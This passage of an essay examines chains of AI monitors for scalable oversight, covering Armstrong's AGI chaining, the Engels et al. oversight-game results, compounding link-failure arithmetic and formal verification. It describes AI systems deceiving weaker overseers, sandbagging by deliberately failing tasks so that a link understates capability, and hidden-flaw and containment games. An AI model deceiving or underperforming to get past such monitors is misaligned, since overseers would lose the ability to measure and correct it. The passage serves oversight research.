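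Armstrong called the method political, because the result would depend on people's decisions along the way, and imperfect, because it aims for a very good outcome instead of the best one. He also asked readers how the proposal could be wrong. *AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, summarises his reservations. If any AI in the chain seems untrustworthy, people should collect diagnostic information and start again from the beginning. If the chain does not let people shut it down, they can only negotiate. The worst case is an unnoticed failure in one link, which Armstrong thought would probably be fatal.

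The chain would also be slow, because each AI has to be simple enough for the previous one to understand, and people have to understand the first one every time they start again. Armstrong expected the outcome to fall well short of the best possible future, partly because the chain would learn only from current human values.

His chain was meant to check whether an AI is trustworthy, but people could also use one to measure capability. Each AI would estimate how capable the next one is, then help measure the one after that. It could do this by setting tasks and checking answers, so it wouldn't need to know that all the next AI's beliefs are true, which is the kind of knowledge Alexander's theorem rules out. But it would have to report its results honestly, so people would still need some reason to trust it.

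A common objection to chains of monitors is that deceiving may be easier than verifying. Intelligent people often can't tell when someone less intelligent is lying to them unless they can collect other evidence. If AI systems have the same difficulty, a monitor may be unable to check a system even slightly more capable than itself.

When measuring capability, the objection applies more to hiding an ability than to faking one. A system can't fake a correct factorisation, but it can easily submit a wrong one deliberately, and the auditing game on sandbagging showed that such underperformance can be hard to detect. A chain that raises an alarm when capability reaches a threshold would therefore be most vulnerable to a link that understates what the next system can do.

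Small steps may not be available either. Developers choose how much computing power to use, but they can't choose exactly how capable the resulting model will be. The judge that underestimated the first reasoning models, for example, had no intermediate models to learn from.

### Measuring how oversight scales

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such chains would succeed. They had language models play games in which a weaker overseer tries to stop or catch a stronger opponent. They gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then compared both with the model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

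They assumed that skill at a particular game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a player can't play the game at all, so small improvements in general ability don't help. Above that, skill rises in a straight line. At some point the player can't improve any further, like someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. If g is the general rating and E the rating in the game,

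- E = E₁ if g is at most g₁,
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂, and
- E = E₂ if g is at least g₂.

For example, if E₁ is 900, g₁ is 1,000, g₂ is 1,400 and α is 0.5, a model with a general rating of 1,200 would have a game rating of 1,000. All models with general ratings above 1,400 would have the same game rating, 1,100. Engels and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game, although some weaker models deviated from it. In the four main games, they ignored the upper limit when calculating the chances of success.

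These are the results, with the chance that oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 general Elo points above the first overseer:

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a player with a hidden role | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Judging a debate | Rises | Stays about the same | 51.7% |
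| Finding a hidden flaw in software | Nearly flat | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a role-play | Rises | Stays about the same | 9.4% |

The debate result is only slightly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. It looks much better than the results for the other three games, but random play almost never works in those. The debate estimate approaches 50% as the gap grows.

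The software game also shows that a rating can be hard to interpret. Stronger opponents had higher ratings because they were more likely to create a flaw that worked, not because they hid flaws better. Overseers spotted working flaws about as often as they did against weaker opponents.

Nobody has run a whole chain of this kind. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the rest from the fitted lines. They told the models to deceive, which may not resemble deception by a system with its own reasons to deceive. The games also test whether an overseer can defeat an opponent, not what the opponent can do.

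### Many small steps or a few large ones

Smaller steps make each link in a chain more reliable, but they require more links, and each added link is another chance to fail. If five links each hold independently with probability 0.9, the chain holds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With ten such links, the probability falls to about 0.35. For a five-link chain to hold with probability 0.9, each link has to hold with probability of about 0.98.

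Engels and colleagues calculate the best number of steps by multiplying the chances for all the links. In the simplest case, skill at the game rises by one point for each point of general ability, for both sides. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and a the overseer's advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability. Then the chance that each link holds is

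p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400)),

and the chance for the whole chain is pⁿ. Suppose the gap is 1,000 points and the overseer's advantage is 600:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance for each link | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 500 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 200 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 100 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 50 | 96% | 44% |

Five or six steps work best here. With more steps, the added risk of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps, because even a step with no gap would fail about 3% of the time.

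A chain of monitors helps only if the game gives the overseer an advantage when both sides are equally capable. If neither side has that advantage and the total gap is 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that one step also appears best whenever the opponent has the advantage. People would therefore need to know which side has the advantage before deciding how many monitors to use.

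The calculation is correct even if the links aren't independent, as long as each probability is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier ones have held. But tests of single steps don't measure that chance, because a later overseer would itself be a product of the earlier steps.

When a chain is used for measurement, a link can also be slightly wrong without failing completely, and these errors accumulate. Suppose each monitor estimates how far the next one is ahead of it with a typical error of 0.5 ability units, which is about what pairwise judging achieved in its more successful tests. If the errors are independent, the typical error after five links is 0.5 × √5, or about 1.1 units, but if every monitor underestimates the next by 0.5 units, the final estimate is 2.5 units too low.

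People can catch some of these errors by testing the final system directly. If it solves tasks that a checker can grade, the result is a lower bound on its capability that doesn't depend on the chain. If the chain's estimate is below this bound, the chain must contain a mistake. The test wouldn't reveal an underestimate that is still above the bound.

### Where the regress ends

A chain of monitors can end if each monitor is easier to check than the thing it checks and people can check the last one themselves. This often works for formal proofs. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a large program called Prover9 searched for proofs and a separate program called Ivy checked them. Other researchers had already used a third program, ACL2, to prove Ivy sound. A reader therefore has to trust ACL2 but not Prover9.

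The dissertation is about a similar regress for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A corrupted compiler can insert malicious code into everything it translates, including new copies of itself, so reading its source code won't reveal the problem. To check a suspect compiler, people translate its source code with a second, independent compiler. They use the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again, then compare the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the two match, the suspect contains nothing that isn't in its source code, provided that the second compiler isn't corrupted in a way that affects the result. The second compiler can be much slower and simpler than the suspect.

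A chain can also go upwards from something people can inspect. *Metamath Zero* describes Milawa, a theorem prover that starts with a verifier, A, simple enough for people to read. A checks a proof that a more powerful verifier, B, is correct, B does the same for C, and so on. This resembles Armstrong's chain, but each link is a formal proof, and "correct" means the same thing at every level. If A works as intended, adding links doesn't make the chain less reliable. The later verifiers are more powerful because they can accept larger steps in a proof, not because they have goals or skills that A can't assess.

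Even then, people have to accept something without further proof. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* aims to reduce this to the verifier's machine code and the statement of its correctness theorem. People have to read both and rely on the hardware, but they don't have to trust the compiler or read the proof.

Language-model judges fit this pattern only when they produce reasons that are easier to check than the original answer. If a judge identifies the line where a calculation fails, another monitor can check that line. But if it only rates a business plan as good, checking the verdict generally means evaluating the plan again. The second monitor then needs about as much skill as the first, and a third doesn't make the task easier. People can stop adding monitors only by testing one on plans whose results they already know, but that test doesn't show how well it would judge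 a plan that goes beyond anything they have seen.
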